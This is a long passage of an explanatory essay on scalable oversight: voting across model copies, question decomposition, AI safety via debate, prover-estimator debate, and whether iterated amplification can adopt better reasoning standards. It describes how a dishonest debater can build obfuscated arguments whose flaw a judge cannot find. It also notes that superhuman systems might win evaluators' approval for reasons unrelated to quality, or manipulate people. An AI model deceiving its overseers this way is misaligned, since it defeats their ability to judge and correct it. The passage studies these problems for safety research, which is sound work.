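But this assumes that the copies make their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that every copy gets the same three steps in every thousand wrong, and that only the remaining mistakes are independent. Each copy is still right on 99 per cent of steps, but the vote now gets the whole answer right only 82 per cent of the time. Adding more copies can't raise this above 83 per cent.

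Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two judges both accept a false claim,

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are their error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. In the example with traps, ρ is about 0.3, and two copies go wrong together thirty times as often as they would by chance.

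Real models are about this similar. When Gorbett and colleagues asked 15 open models to judge claims from five datasets, the correlation between two models' errors was about 0.25, and both models accepted 13 per cent of the false claims. Copies of a single model would presumably be more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a more extreme case, in which a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions they both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to share more of their errors.

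A developer can catch some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked two models to judge a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. But the check misses the error if both accept only the false claim, because their answers are as consistent as those of two models that are right.

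Voting can support extremely long chains of steps when the steps are clear and errors are independent. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Leading models working alone had failed beyond five or six disks.

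Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate model call and sampled answers until one was *k* votes ahead. If the right answer comes up with probability *p* and a single wrong answer takes the rest, the right one wins with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

With *p* at 0.99 and a lead of four votes, a step goes wrong about once in 96 million. The chance of a perfect solution is then 99 per cent, and each move takes about four calls. The system, which used fairly small models, made every move correctly. It also discarded badly formatted replies, since a model that gets the format wrong may have got the reasoning wrong too.

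Nobody trained a model on these results. A program can check every move, and the researchers defined the steps in advance. Someone comparing two transit systems has neither advantage. Voting also works only if no wrong answer is more likely than the right one.

In iterated amplification, distilling the answers and running the model at a low temperature can filter out some of the inconsistent errors that voting would remove. But mistakes shared across the answers survive, and the next round builds on them.

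### Questions that do not split cleanly

Ought (2020) tested whether people can judge an argument when each of them sees only one step of it. An expert read a Roger Ebert film review and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, with the expert's judgment of the whole review deciding which. The expert then argued for the claim, whether or not it was true, using subclaims and short quotes. A second expert added quotes that undermined the argument. Participants who had not read the review each estimated how likely a single step was to hold, and the procedure rejected the claim if any step failed.

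Participants who saw only the claim were guessing, and got 20 out of 51 right. When participants judged the steps of two-level arguments, the procedure gave the right verdict on 34 of 49 claims, or 69 per cent. It accepted only one of the 25 false claims, but also only 10 of the 24 true ones. The 69 per cent figure overstates the method's accuracy, because Ought chose the cut-off for accepting a step after seeing the results. Two other settings gave accuracies of 59 and 55 per cent, barely better than chance.

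The arguments averaged only 4.2 steps, so errors can add up even in a small tree. If participants accept each sound step 81 per cent of the time, and these judgments are independent, they accept every step of a sound argument of this length only about 42 per cent of the time. This matches the share of true claims that the procedure accepted.

Other mistakes came from the splitting itself. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotes, the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats", which could describe school pupils, but meant that they were immature adults. The evidence for this was scattered through the review, and no short quote could convey it. Another reviewer praised a film by describing its scenes at length, without saying in any one sentence that the film was good.

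Participants were also bad at noticing missing evidence. At one setting, judges accepted nine false claims, and in eight of these cases they had overlooked the absence of key evidence. Ought expected deeper trees to do better, but its results did not show that two levels were better than one.

### Summarising books from summaries of their parts

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues came closer to the full procedure in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) by training a model on judgments that people made with the model's help. They cut novels into passages and trained GPT-3 to summarise each one. The model then summarised groups of summaries, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book.

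Paid labellers supplied the training targets at every level, both by writing summaries for the model to copy and by choosing the better of two summaries by the model. At the upper levels they worked from the model's own lower-level summaries, so they did not need to read the book. Collecting the same judgments from people who had read the whole book would have cost over 50 times as much per example.

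To test the result, two labellers read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. Over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15 per cent scored 5, scores that human summaries sometimes received. On average, though, the model's summaries were clearly worse than the human ones.

The whole-book summaries also scored lower than the model's work on any of the separate parts, as we would expect if errors add up. Some of these errors came from missing context. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the heroine for her hand in a dance. The model saw only that passage and reported a marriage proposal. Splitting a book can also hide a clue that matters only at the end of a detective story, or a romance that develops through hints too small to appear in any chapter summary.

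The model also received unfamiliar input at the upper levels when Wu and colleagues ran the whole procedure again. It had learned to combine summaries written by an earlier version, but training had changed how it wrote its own. The problem was worse later in a book and higher in the tree. The researchers did not measure its size, but they found that more training on the lowest level generally improved the summaries one level up.

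Training on the whole tree was disappointing. A model trained only on the first branch did about as well, and the last whole-tree model was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues also split the books by a fixed rule and left out distillation, so no model learned to summarise a book in one step.

### Questions about scientific papers

In *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues had a developer improve how a question was split. The developer starts with a simple program that makes a few model calls and runs it on papers for which the right answers are known. For each wrong answer, the developer finds the call that caused it, then splits that call further or rewords it. For example, a program that looks for the placebo in a medical trial might first list the experiments in the paper and then ask about each one.

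The revised programs were more accurate on papers held out for testing. Accuracy rose from 25 to 65 per cent at describing placebos, from 53 to 70 per cent at judging whether participants had followed their treatment, and from 38 to 69 per cent on questions about language-processing papers. But the developer could always consult an answer key, so these gains do not show that people can find a good way to split a question when nobody knows the answer. Most of the improvement came from helping the model navigate a long text.

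Even when a question is split well, the answers to the subquestions still have to be combined. Reppert and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that when models answered every subquestion correctly, they still got the original question wrong about 40 per cent of the time. Models made this error less often when they wrote out their reasoning.

### Models that call copies of themselves

In newer systems, the model splits up the task itself. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) put a long text in a programming environment where the model could write code to search it, cut it up and send the pieces to other model calls. Those calls could make further calls, down to a set depth. In the GPT-5 tests, the calls went to the smaller GPT-5-mini rather than to exact copies of GPT-5.

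The table shows scores out of 100 on three tasks. One was to label nearly every entry in a long list and add up the results, another to compare nearly every pair of entries, and the third to answer questions about a large body of code.

| | Model alone | Code, no helpers | One level of helpers | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5: labels | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
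| GPT-5: pairs | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5: code | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder: labels | 36.0 | 43.5 | 48.0 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder: pairs | 0.1 | 17.3 | 23.1 | 19.0 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder: code | 20.0 | 66.0 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 44.0 |

GPT-5 gained most on the pairs task, where writing code added 44 points and helpers added another 32. Qwen3-Coder, an open model, did worse on the code questions with each extra level of helpers. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab say this is because the model often makes programming errors, and helpers that also write code pass the problem on. But on a fourth task, searching a thousand documents, Qwen3-Coder's score rose from 46 without helpers to 69 with three levels.

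How a model splits a problem can matter more than the help it gets. GPT-5.2 solved 39 per cent of a set of long reasoning problems alone and 51 per cent with helpers. With helpers, it improved greatly in logic and chess, but its score fell from 26 to 6 per cent in mathematics and from 40 to 11 per cent in computer science. When the researchers added hints about how to split the problems, its score rose to 32 per cent in mathematics, 46 per cent in computer science and 66 per cent overall.

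Zhang, Kraska and Khattab also trained two small models to work with helpers. The first copied 1,000 selected records of a much larger model at work, so its training target came from another model. Its scores on the four tasks rose by a median of 28 per cent. The second was trained with reinforcement learning on a task that a program can score, which provides an external check. It trained on texts of 64,000 tokens, and the skill carried over to texts of a million tokens.

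Both models learned to manage helpers but not to answer without them, so these experiments do not test distillation. They also provide little evidence about considered human judgment, because the scores came from answer keys.

### A flaw that nobody looks at

A helper may return its answer without its reasoning. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), for example, describes models that solve each subproblem in a separate workspace and return only the result. This keeps each call short, but the calling model gets no record of how a wrong answer was produced.

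A question that is split in two, with each part split in two again, becomes 1,024 small questions after ten levels. If one small answer is wrong and makes the final answer wrong, a person who checks by following random branches from top to bottom has one chance in 1,024 of finding the mistake on each attempt. They would need over 3,000 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance.

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed giving this search to an opponent. Two models take turns making short statements, and a person then decides which gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each model benefits from finding flaws in the other's argument. An opponent that knows where the mistake is can lead the judge to it in ten choices, by picking the branch that contains it at each level.

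*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a computer program. The opponent says one function returns the wrong value. The change's author traces the function's steps, and the opponent objects to a step that relies on a software library. The author cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the program uses a different version. The judge can check the version without understanding the rest of the code.

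### When neither side can find the flaw

In a debate, an opponent can only point out a flaw they have found. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics questions and found what is called the obfuscated-arguments problem: a dishonest debater could often build an argument whose flaw neither side could locate. Both debaters knew the conclusion was wrong, but the honest one could only say that each step had a small chance of being the wrong one.

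Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a huge product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but finding its factors is far too hard. A dishonest debater picks a number *X* and argues that RSA-2048 has no factor below *X* and none above it, so it must be prime. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but cannot tell which. If the debate continues into either half, the dishonest debater splits that half in the same way, and nearly every small claim that the judge checks is true.

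Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat debate in practice, because the honest debater could explain why factors are hard to find. The physics arguments were harder to deal with. To build one, a debater looks for a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50 per cent likely to be true if their answer is wrong. The debater argues that this subclaim is true and supports their answer, then defends it with another subclaim chosen in the same way. If the answer is wrong, the debater soon has several false but plausible claims to build on.

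A judge cannot simply distrust long arguments, because honest ones can be just as long. In two honest arguments about the physics questions, the debaters wrote out about 30 steps before the argument was half finished. The judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a single step to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

The honest debater's own reasoning may be much shorter. An expert can rely on concepts and experience that a layperson lacks, and may be right to feel 90 per cent sure without being able to justify that confidence in steps the layperson can check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* argues similarly that a model may solve a problem quickly even though a solution that a person could check is too long for the model to write out.

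The same problem affects amplification, because H also relies on a tree of answers that nobody can check in full. Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust a large argument only if random checks would find its flaws. The argument must be either small enough for them to find a single flaw, or robust enough to fail only if it has many flaws. They believe that many important decisions cannot be justified by either kind of argument.

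### Rewarding an opponent for honest uncertainty

Brown-Cohen and colleagues address this problem by making the opponent's task easier. One model, the prover, splits the question into subclaims. Its opponent, the estimator, only has to assign each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover then picks a subclaim and judges whether its probability is too high, too low or about right. The debate continues with that subclaim until a person judges a small claim at the end. The prover gains in proportion to the error in the estimator's probability, but only if the prover was right about the direction of the error.

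Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither model knows which. The estimator can give each a 90 per cent chance of being true. Whichever subclaim the prover chooses is probably true, so the estimator is wrong by only 10 percentage points. If the prover uses the same trick again, the error shrinks to about 1 point, so obfuscation gives the prover very little advantage.

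But the estimator can cast doubt on a sound argument in the same way. To prevent this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the argument to be stable. This means that if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, where ρ is fairly small.

For a proof of 1,000 steps, all of which must be right, ρ is 1,000. An estimator could give the conclusion only a 50 per cent chance of being right while giving each step just a 0.05 per cent chance of being wrong. An honest prover can gain very little by correcting such a small error.

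By contrast, if two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, about a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong before they stopped being a majority. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that ρ is 4 here, however many studies there are. To give the conclusion even odds, the estimator must assign at least one study a doubt of 12.5 per cent or more, and the honest prover can challenge that estimate.

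They prove that an honest prover wins if it has a stable argument and can answer all its subquestions correctly. An estimator with limited extra computation can keep a dishonest prover's average reward low, even when the argument is obfuscated. An unstable argument loses whether it is true or false, so instability makes the method less useful but does not let false answers win.

This improves on ordinary debate but only partly solves the problem. The guarantee covers average performance over many questions, so the judge may still choose the wrong side on a particular one. It also excludes true conclusions for which every workable argument is fragile. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a proof checker could replace human judgment in the mathematical parts of a debate.

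The estimator may also need a lot of computation. If each claim splits into *q* subclaims, the bound on that computation contains the factor q × 2^(3q), which is 128 for two subclaims but about 11 billion for ten. Yet when a claim splits into two necessary halves, ρ is 2, so stability gives no advantage over searching both. The method saves the most work when ρ is much smaller than *q*, as with a large body of overlapping evidence, and such arguments may need a large *q*.

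The proof also shows only that a good estimator exists. It constructs one by repeatedly comparing the estimator's probabilities with the true answers, but nobody has those answers for the questions that matter, so training would have to find a good estimator without them. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because the definition of stability contained a mistake, and three of the authors corrected it.

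Brown-Cohen and colleagues report no experiments of their own. They mention earlier studies, mostly with language models as both debaters and judges, that found some evidence that debate makes judgments more accurate. But a judge who does better on standard test questions might still be unable to handle an argument whose flaw neither debater can find.

Even a perfect search for flaws depends on the person who judges the final claim. An honest debater who leads the judge to the claim that two dice add up to 7 one time in six will lose if the judge is sure that it is one time in eleven.

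## Whether each target can take up better standards of reasoning

A debate judge who is sure that two dice sum to 7 one time in eleven will reject the right answer, one in six, until someone teaches the judge to count combinations. Both the judge and any model trained on the judge's verdicts need a better standard of reasoning. Whether the model can acquire one depends partly on what happens to its training target when a better standard becomes available.

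### The argument for a target that moves

The argument in favour of amplification runs as follows:

1. A copying model trains on a fixed record, and its loss rises whenever its answers depart from the frequencies in that record, even if the departure is an improvement.
2. If the people in the record rarely or never used a better method, training therefore pushes the model away from the answers that method would give.
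3. In iterated amplification, the target is what a person concludes with the current model's help, and the developer collects these conclusions again in each round.
4. If the help leads the person to a better method and the person accepts it, their conclusions change, and so does the target.
5. Amplification can therefore reward a better reasoning standard that copying would penalise.

Within a single round, amplification is as strict as copying. If the assisted person still gives the old answer, a model that gives a better one has a higher loss. The two differ only when the developer collects new answers for the next round.

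The argument also shows only that amplification *can* take up a better standard. Somebody has to find the better method, and the person has to accept it. It doesn't show that amplification is the only way, because a program that scores answers can also reward a method that no person has used.

### A question about a medical test

In 1978, Casscells and colleagues asked 60 doctors and students at Harvard Medical School's teaching hospitals the following question: A disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test for it has a false positive rate of 5 per cent. If someone tests positive and you know nothing about their symptoms, what is the chance that they have the disease?

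If the test catches every real case, the answer is about 2 per cent. Out of 1,000 people, 1 is ill and tests positive. Of the 999 healthy people, 5 per cent, or about 50, also test positive. So only about 1 in 51 people with a positive result is ill. *Statistical Foundations for Precision Medicine* (Manrai, 2015) reports that 11 of the 60 gave this answer and 27 said 95 per cent. People get 95 per cent if they subtract the false positive rate from 100 and ignore how rare the disease is.

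Manrai and colleagues repeated the survey in July 2013 with 61 doctors and students at a hospital in the Boston area. This time 14 were right, and again 27 said 95 per cent. The small improvement could easily be due to chance. The median answer was 66 per cent, about 33 times the true figure.

Some of the respondents explained their answers, and the explanations suggest that they were following wrong rules rather than making careless arithmetic mistakes. One cardiologist wrote that the predictive value of a positive test "does not depend on prevalence" (how common the disease is). A junior doctor expected positive results to be *more* reliable for rare diseases.

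A model that exactly copies the 1978 answers is right 18 per cent of the time at temperature 1. Close to temperature 0, it gives the answer "95 per cent" every time and is never right. If it started giving the right answer more often, further training to copy the 1978 answers would undo the improvement, as with the bat puzzle.

Cosmides and Tooby (1996) gave the same question to 25 Stanford students, who could take as long as they liked. Only three of them got it right. Another 25 students read a version that described the facts as numbers of people. It told them that 1 in every 1,000 Americans has the disease and that 50 in every 1,000 healthy people test positive, and asked how many of those who test positive would actually be ill. A third group read this version but first answered four easier questions about a random sample of 1,000 people:

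1. How many will have the disease?
2. How many will have the disease and test positive?
3. How many will be healthy and test positive?
4. How many will test positive in total?

The table shows what each group answered, and what a copier trained on its answers would say at a low temperature.

| Group | Right | Most common answer | Copier close to temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors and students, 1978 | 18% | 95% | Always wrong |
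| Doctors and students, 2013 | 23% | 95% | Always wrong |
| Stanford, original wording | 12% | 95% | Always wrong |
| Stanford, numbers of people | 56% | 2% | Always right |
| Stanford, numbers of people and easier questions | 76% | 2% | Always right |

The extra, easier questions may have helped less than the table suggests, because the groups were small. When Cosmides and Tooby removed the remaining percentages from the wording, 76 per cent of 50 students answered correctly without the extra questions, and 72 per cent of 25 did with them. Thinking in terms of people instead of percentages seems to explain most of the improvement.

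Most of these students had little or no training in statistics, and nobody taught them Bayes' rule, the formula statisticians use for such problems. But Cosmides and Tooby chose the wording and the questions, so the better method came from them. A developer who copied the third group's answers would get a better model only because someone had already improved how those students reasoned.

### How a person could adopt counting as a rule

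In amplification, the person H has to come up with the easier questions. Suppose H starts out like the 27 people who said 95 per cent. In the first round, H works alone and gives that answer, and the model X learns to give it too.

In a later round, H wonders what would happen if a town of 1,000 people took the test. H asks one copy of X how many people in the town would have the disease, another how many healthy people would test positive, and a third how many positive results that makes. The copies answer 1, 50 and 51. H now sees a conflict, because if 95 per cent were right, about 48 of those 51 people would be ill, but only 1 is. H changes the answer to 2 per cent, and X trains on the new answer.

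None of the copies knew more than H, who could have answered each small question alone. The improvement came from combining the answers, so X can help H reach a better conclusion even though X has learned only to answer as H would.

So far H has corrected one answer. To turn counting into a rule, H can also ask which method to use to work out what a test result means. H's answer might be to imagine 1,000 cases and count how many fall into each group. X learns this answer like any other and can suggest the method when H faces a similar problem. H′, the model that stands in for H, trains on transcripts in which H asks for the counts, so it learns to ask for them too.

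The rule can then spread to other subjects. Suppose 1 in 200 machine parts has a crack, and a scanner flags every cracked part but also 2 per cent of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 parts, the scanner flags the 5 cracked parts and about 20 sound ones. So only about 20 per cent of the flagged parts have cracks, whereas someone who used the old rule would have said 98 per cent.

This works only if the developer discards the old answers, as the software did in the 2018 experiments. If half of X's examples of the disease question still came from the first round, X would learn to answer "95 per cent" half the time.

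The difficult step is getting H to think of the town. Nothing in the procedure guarantees that H will, and most people in both hospital surveys apparently did not. A developer could make this more likely by asking H to work out important answers in two different ways and investigate whenever the answers disagree. That is itself a reasoning standard, and it would probably catch more errors than a rule about medical tests, but someone would have to teach it to H.

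### Text that already contains the correction

One objection is that a model trained to copy human answers can learn any standard that someone has written down, and web text contains many explanations of the famous disease question.

This is correct, and it means the argument applies to far fewer standards. But a copier may know a method without using it. *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence* (2023) tested early chatbots on a question about mammograms, a type of question psychologists had used since at least 1980. In one version, the right answer was 7.7 per cent, but three models made mistakes that people often make. Two GPT models answered 10 per cent, which was the prevalence of the disease, and Google's Bard answered 80 per cent, the share of real cases that the test detects.

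The models' training text almost certainly contained the correct method, but it also contained writing by people who ignored it. In 2023, a user who didn't know the method would have had trouble choosing a prompt that got a model to use it, or noticing when a model hadn't. Developers can fix this by training a model on examples of the better method. To do so, they have to decide which of the standards in the text is better, and they can't decide that by counting how often each one appears.

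The argument still applies to standards that nobody has recorded. A copier trained only on text from before 1763, when Thomas Bayes's essay was published, would have had no statement of Bayes' rule to imitate. We can't list the standards missing from today's text, but it would be surprising if there were none. Missing standards are perhaps most likely in fields where people still disagree about method, such as moral philosophy.

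### Predicting how standards will change

A model trained to copy human answers might also learn how standards of reasoning have changed over time. Its training documents often have dates, so it could extrapolate the trend. If asked for a statistics textbook from 2040, it might then use better methods than any living author does.

The two hospital surveys show how little a trend can help. Between 1978 and 2013, the share of right answers rose from 18 to 23 per cent. If we take that rise at face value and assume it continues at the same pace, most respondents would get the question right by about 2218, and until then a model that continued the trend would predict that most respondents would answer wrongly.

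This trend also concerns the popularity of a known method. To predict a method that nobody has found, a model would have to find it, perhaps by working through the same reasoning as its future discoverer. A very good predictor might manage this. But the 2040 textbook doesn't exist yet, so training cannot compare the model's attempt with it. The model learns to predict existing text, and its predictions of later text depend on how well that ability carries over.

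Developers could test whether copying can go beyond the standards of reasoning in its training text. They could train a model on text written before some date and see whether it can produce methods that people discovered afterwards. Success would be good evidence that copying can do this, at least in fields where we can recognise progress. In ethics, the developers would first have to decide which later changes were improvements.

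What people will think can also differ from what they should think. An accurate forecast of a 2040 textbook would include its mistakes. A developer who wants considered judgment would have to ask for something else, such as what the textbook's author would say after another ten years of work, which no record contains.

### When people reject a better standard or accept a worse one

The fourth step of the argument assumes that H accepts the better method. The cardiologist who thought prevalence was irrelevant might look at the count, decide it must involve a trick, and keep the old rule.

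Even people who receive the facts in a helpful form often get the answer wrong. *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* describes a randomised trial with 329 medical and psychology students. When the information was given as numbers of people, 36 per cent of the students correctly worked out what a positive test meant, compared with only 22 per cent when the same information was given as odds and likelihood ratios.

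Counting helped, but nearly two thirds of the students still got the problem wrong. The benefit was smaller among those who had not seen such problems before, and among the psychology students it was too small to distinguish from chance. If H were a typical participant in this trial, the amplified target would usually be wrong. Copying the target's most common answer might not help either. In Cosmides and Tooby's study, 28 per cent of the students who were given numbers of people but no easier questions gave the same wrong answer (1 in 1,000).

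Someone can also follow a rule and still disapprove of others who follow it. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, tested two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in more than 5,000 trials. The models performed about as well as people on problems that called for Bayes' rule. But when they rated the competence and morality of a person who had reasoned the same way, they condemned that person. People do this too, but less strongly.

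A grader with this habit would train a model to stop using a rule that the grader also follows. This matters for versions of amplification in which H, perhaps with a model's help, scores answers instead of writing them. But the disapproval may not be a mistake. Vitali and Banaji warn that accurate statistics can conflict with norms of fairness, and judging a person by the statistics of a group may be unfair even when the statistics are right. A person who rejects a more accurate standard for this reason is making a value judgment, and so is a developer who overrules them.

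H might also accept a standard that is worse than the old one, or apply a good one too widely. Cosmides and Tooby note that the answer of 2 per cent assumes the patient is a random member of the population. Doctors usually test people because something seems wrong with them. Suppose that 1 in 10 patients with certain symptoms has the disease. Out of 1,000 such patients, 100 are ill and test positive, and 45 of the 900 healthy ones also test positive. A patient who tests positive then has a 100 in 145 chance of being ill, or 69 per cent. If H had adopted the rule "always start from how common the disease is in the country", H would still say 2 per cent, and might send sick people home.

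If H accepts a bad rule, X learns it, and the copies of X that H consults begin to apply it too, so H has fewer chances to notice the mistake. Amplification can therefore take up worse standards as well as better ones, whereas the standards in a fixed record of human answers cannot get worse.

### Philosophy that people would endorse

We can tell that counting cases is an improvement because the disease question has a right answer. For many moral and philosophical questions, it is unclear whether there is one. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, asks how AI systems should reason about such questions.

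Carlsmith describes philosophy as, among other things, a way of extending our concepts to unfamiliar cases. We have firm judgments about some ordinary examples of honesty or harm, and we look for principles that fit them. When a principle conflicts with a judgment, we revise one or the other. Philosophers call the result reflective equilibrium, a state in which our principles and our judgments about particular cases support each other.

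Advanced AI systems will often have to take up better standards of reasoning for themselves, because they will meet situations that people have never considered. Carlsmith thinks they need both the capability to do the sort of philosophy that people would endorse on reflection and the disposition to do that sort rather than another.

He expects sufficiently advanced systems to acquire the capability by default, though possibly too late for some of the work that needs it. A superintelligent system would know better than we do how people would extend their ethics to a new case. The disposition worries him more, because a system could know how people would reason without reasoning that way itself.

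A copying model may also be capable of careful philosophy, but its training rewards being careful only as often as its sources were. Amplification rewards reasoning that H endorses after receiving help. This is closer to the disposition Carlsmith wants, as long as the help does not distort what H endorses.

Carlsmith calls the goal "human-like" philosophy instead of "correct" philosophy to allow for questions without an objectively right answer. His example is whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. People may care about answering this in their own way, even if they can't describe it, and another intelligent species might reasonably answer differently. If so, teaching philosophy to an AI would be more like bringing it up in a culture than like teaching it physics.

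He does not think the AI's philosophy has to be perfect. People get philosophical questions wrong all the time, and most of these mistakes do limited damage. An AI that is unsure can often ask someone. It also doesn't need sophisticated philosophy to see that it should not kill people or lie about its motives.

Manipulation is a harder case. An advanced AI might be able to predict that a person will give opposite answers depending on how it explains a problem. Asking the person which explanation is fair may not help, because the wording of that question could also affect the reply.

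Something similar happened with the disease test in Cosmides and Tooby's study. The original wording led most students to answer 95 per cent, while a description in numbers of people led most to answer 2 per cent. We can say the second wording was better because we can calculate the correct answer. If two explanations of a moral problem led H to opposite conclusions, H would have no such calculation to use, so whichever copy of X chose the explanation would also have chosen the standard.

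### From human examples to superhuman evaluation

Carlsmith proposes that developers start teaching models human-like philosophy by collecting excellent examples from people and training models on them. He especially wants examples of someone extending a principle to a new case while facing a real decision, rather than the theoretical argument found in most academic papers. Training in related skills, such as mathematics, law, forecasting and literature, might also help.

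These examples are still a copying target, so they contain only the standards their writers used. The next step would be to have the best human judges evaluate a model's philosophical writing, since they may recognise good reasoning they could not have produced. After that, developers would use methods such as amplification and debate, which are meant to help people evaluate work beyond their unaided ability. Carlsmith hopes this would eventually give better evaluations than any person could.

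He would also study how models behave when they have time to reflect, or even to modify themselves in a safely contained setting. He would use tools that show how a model reached its conclusion, so that people could assess the reasoning as well as the result. AI could help developers at each stage, beginning with systems that are safe but not trusted with delicate philosophical questions. He worries that developers will need to address manipulation sooner, because the systems that help with this research will already be able to manipulate people.

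In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog makes a similar proposal: have human philosophers grade AI systems on their reasoning, and use the grades to produce systems that are somewhat better than most philosophers. Those systems would then grade the next generation, and so on, in what the blogger calls an "escalating ladder".

The graders would reward skill, such as careful distinctions and strong objections, and would try to ignore whether they agreed with the conclusion, unless it was so absurd that something must have gone wrong in the reasoning. Several families of AI could improve in separate series of steps, and people could put more trust in the conclusions that all of them reached.

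In amplification, H takes part in every round or trains a stand-in to do so, but on the ladder people grade only the first generation of AI. Later standards depend on what each generation rates highly in the next. The ladder can therefore move further from present human standards than amplification can, for better or worse.

Training toward considered human judgment can take up better standards of reasoning only if graders can recognise philosophy that is better than their own. Bentham's Bulldog argues that they usually can, since it is easier to see that the moral philosopher Derek Parfit did excellent work than to match it. The example supports the claim that graders can recognise greater skill, but many philosophers who admire Parfit's arguments reject his conclusions. If graders can recognise skill but not truth, each generation may argue better than the last without getting closer to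 the right answer.

Judging a solution can also be as hard as finding one. To be sure that a chess move is the best available, a player has to consider the alternatives and the opponent's replies, which is most of the work of finding the move. To be sure that a philosophical argument succeeds, a grader has to know that there is no good objection, including any that nobody has thought of yet.

If the 60 people asked the disease question in the 1978 survey had each approved only answers that matched their own, the answer "95 per cent" would have received 27 votes and "2 per cent" only 11, so the ladder would have started with the wrong standard. It would have started with the right one if most of them would have changed their minds on seeing the count. The surveys recorded only people's own answers, so we cannot tell from them which is more likely.

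Bentham's Bulldog admits that the ladder might fail. At some level of competence, the ability to recognise good philosophy might stop exceeding the ability to do it. An ideal follower of Kant might also be exactly as good at philosophy as an ideal utilitarian, in which case grading for skill would not favour either. Bentham's Bulldog considers another plan arguably more promising, in which developers choose styles of reasoning by their success on checkable questions. Counting all such methods, Bentham's Bulldog gives perhaps a 60 per cent chance that the world could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions.

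### Doubts about the judges

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has written for years about AI and philosophy, replied to Carlsmith that the essay gave too little weight to the difficulties. People are slow and expensive to consult, whether to write examples or evaluate a model's work. Philosophy also has no final standard that everybody trusts for checking those evaluations. He doubts that present or foreseeable methods can solve either problem.

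Carlsmith accepts part of this. He points out that forecasting and political analysis are also hard to evaluate, but that a forecaster can check short-term predictions against what happens. Ethics has no comparable test. Opinions may converge over time, but we would still not know whether they had converged on the truth.

Dai also thinks that human evaluations are unsafe when a superhuman system is trying hard to score well on them. The system might find arguments that win approval for reasons unrelated to their quality. He considers the methods for helping judges underwhelming so far and thinks they face special difficulties in philosophy. Debate, for example, works best when a long argument comes down to a small claim that a judge can settle, but many philosophical arguments come down to an intuition about which the debaters disagree.

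He also worries that AI might seem competent at philosophy without having learned all the important parts of it. A model could imitate the form of a good argument but lack whatever makes a philosopher notice that a whole line of thought has gone wrong. If AI systems became better than people at nearly everything except philosophy, he fears it would be too late to stop and fix the problem. He later saw one narrow way to avoid this: the systems might realise that they were bad at philosophy and understand why that called for a pause. He expects they would lack this insight by default, but thinks it might be easier to teach than philosophy itself.

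These reasons for doubt don't prove that the methods will fail. Some of them also apply to human philosophers, who lack a final standard and can fall for clever arguments. But philosophers work slowly, and others have decades to object. A model that trains on its own assisted conclusions could go through many rounds of training before anyone outside the process examined the first.

### Where reflection leads

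In the argument for amplification, a person's considered judgment is a single target, but people may reach different conclusions however long they reflect. Suppose two people believe that causing suffering without a good reason is wrong, that medical experiments on pigs are acceptable, and that the same experiments on human infants would not be. Then they learn that pigs can suffer as much as infants.

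One person cares most about simple principles, decides that only the capacity to suffer matters, and comes to oppose the experiments. The other trusts judgments about particular cases more, keeps all three opinions, and concludes that we have special duties to other humans. Both have reached a reflective equilibrium. If each played H, amplification would produce two models that disagreed about pigs, even though neither person had made a logical mistake.

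Some philosophers distrust reflective equilibrium as a standard. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suspected that it would be a mistake to include it in the definition of human-like philosophy, and cited critics such as Peter Singer and Jeff McMahan. McMahan has sketched a foundationalist alternative, in which some moral beliefs have at least some support that does not come from fitting with a person's other beliefs. Bentham's Bulldog raises the related problem that careful reflection may only make a person's beliefs more consistent, so someone who starts from the wrong intuitions could end up with beliefs that are coherent but wrong.

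In the disease example, H could discover the error because 95 per cent did not fit the number of people who would test positive. A person may never have a count like this to check a moral view against. The view can still conflict with their other beliefs, but they can often resolve the conflict in more than one way.

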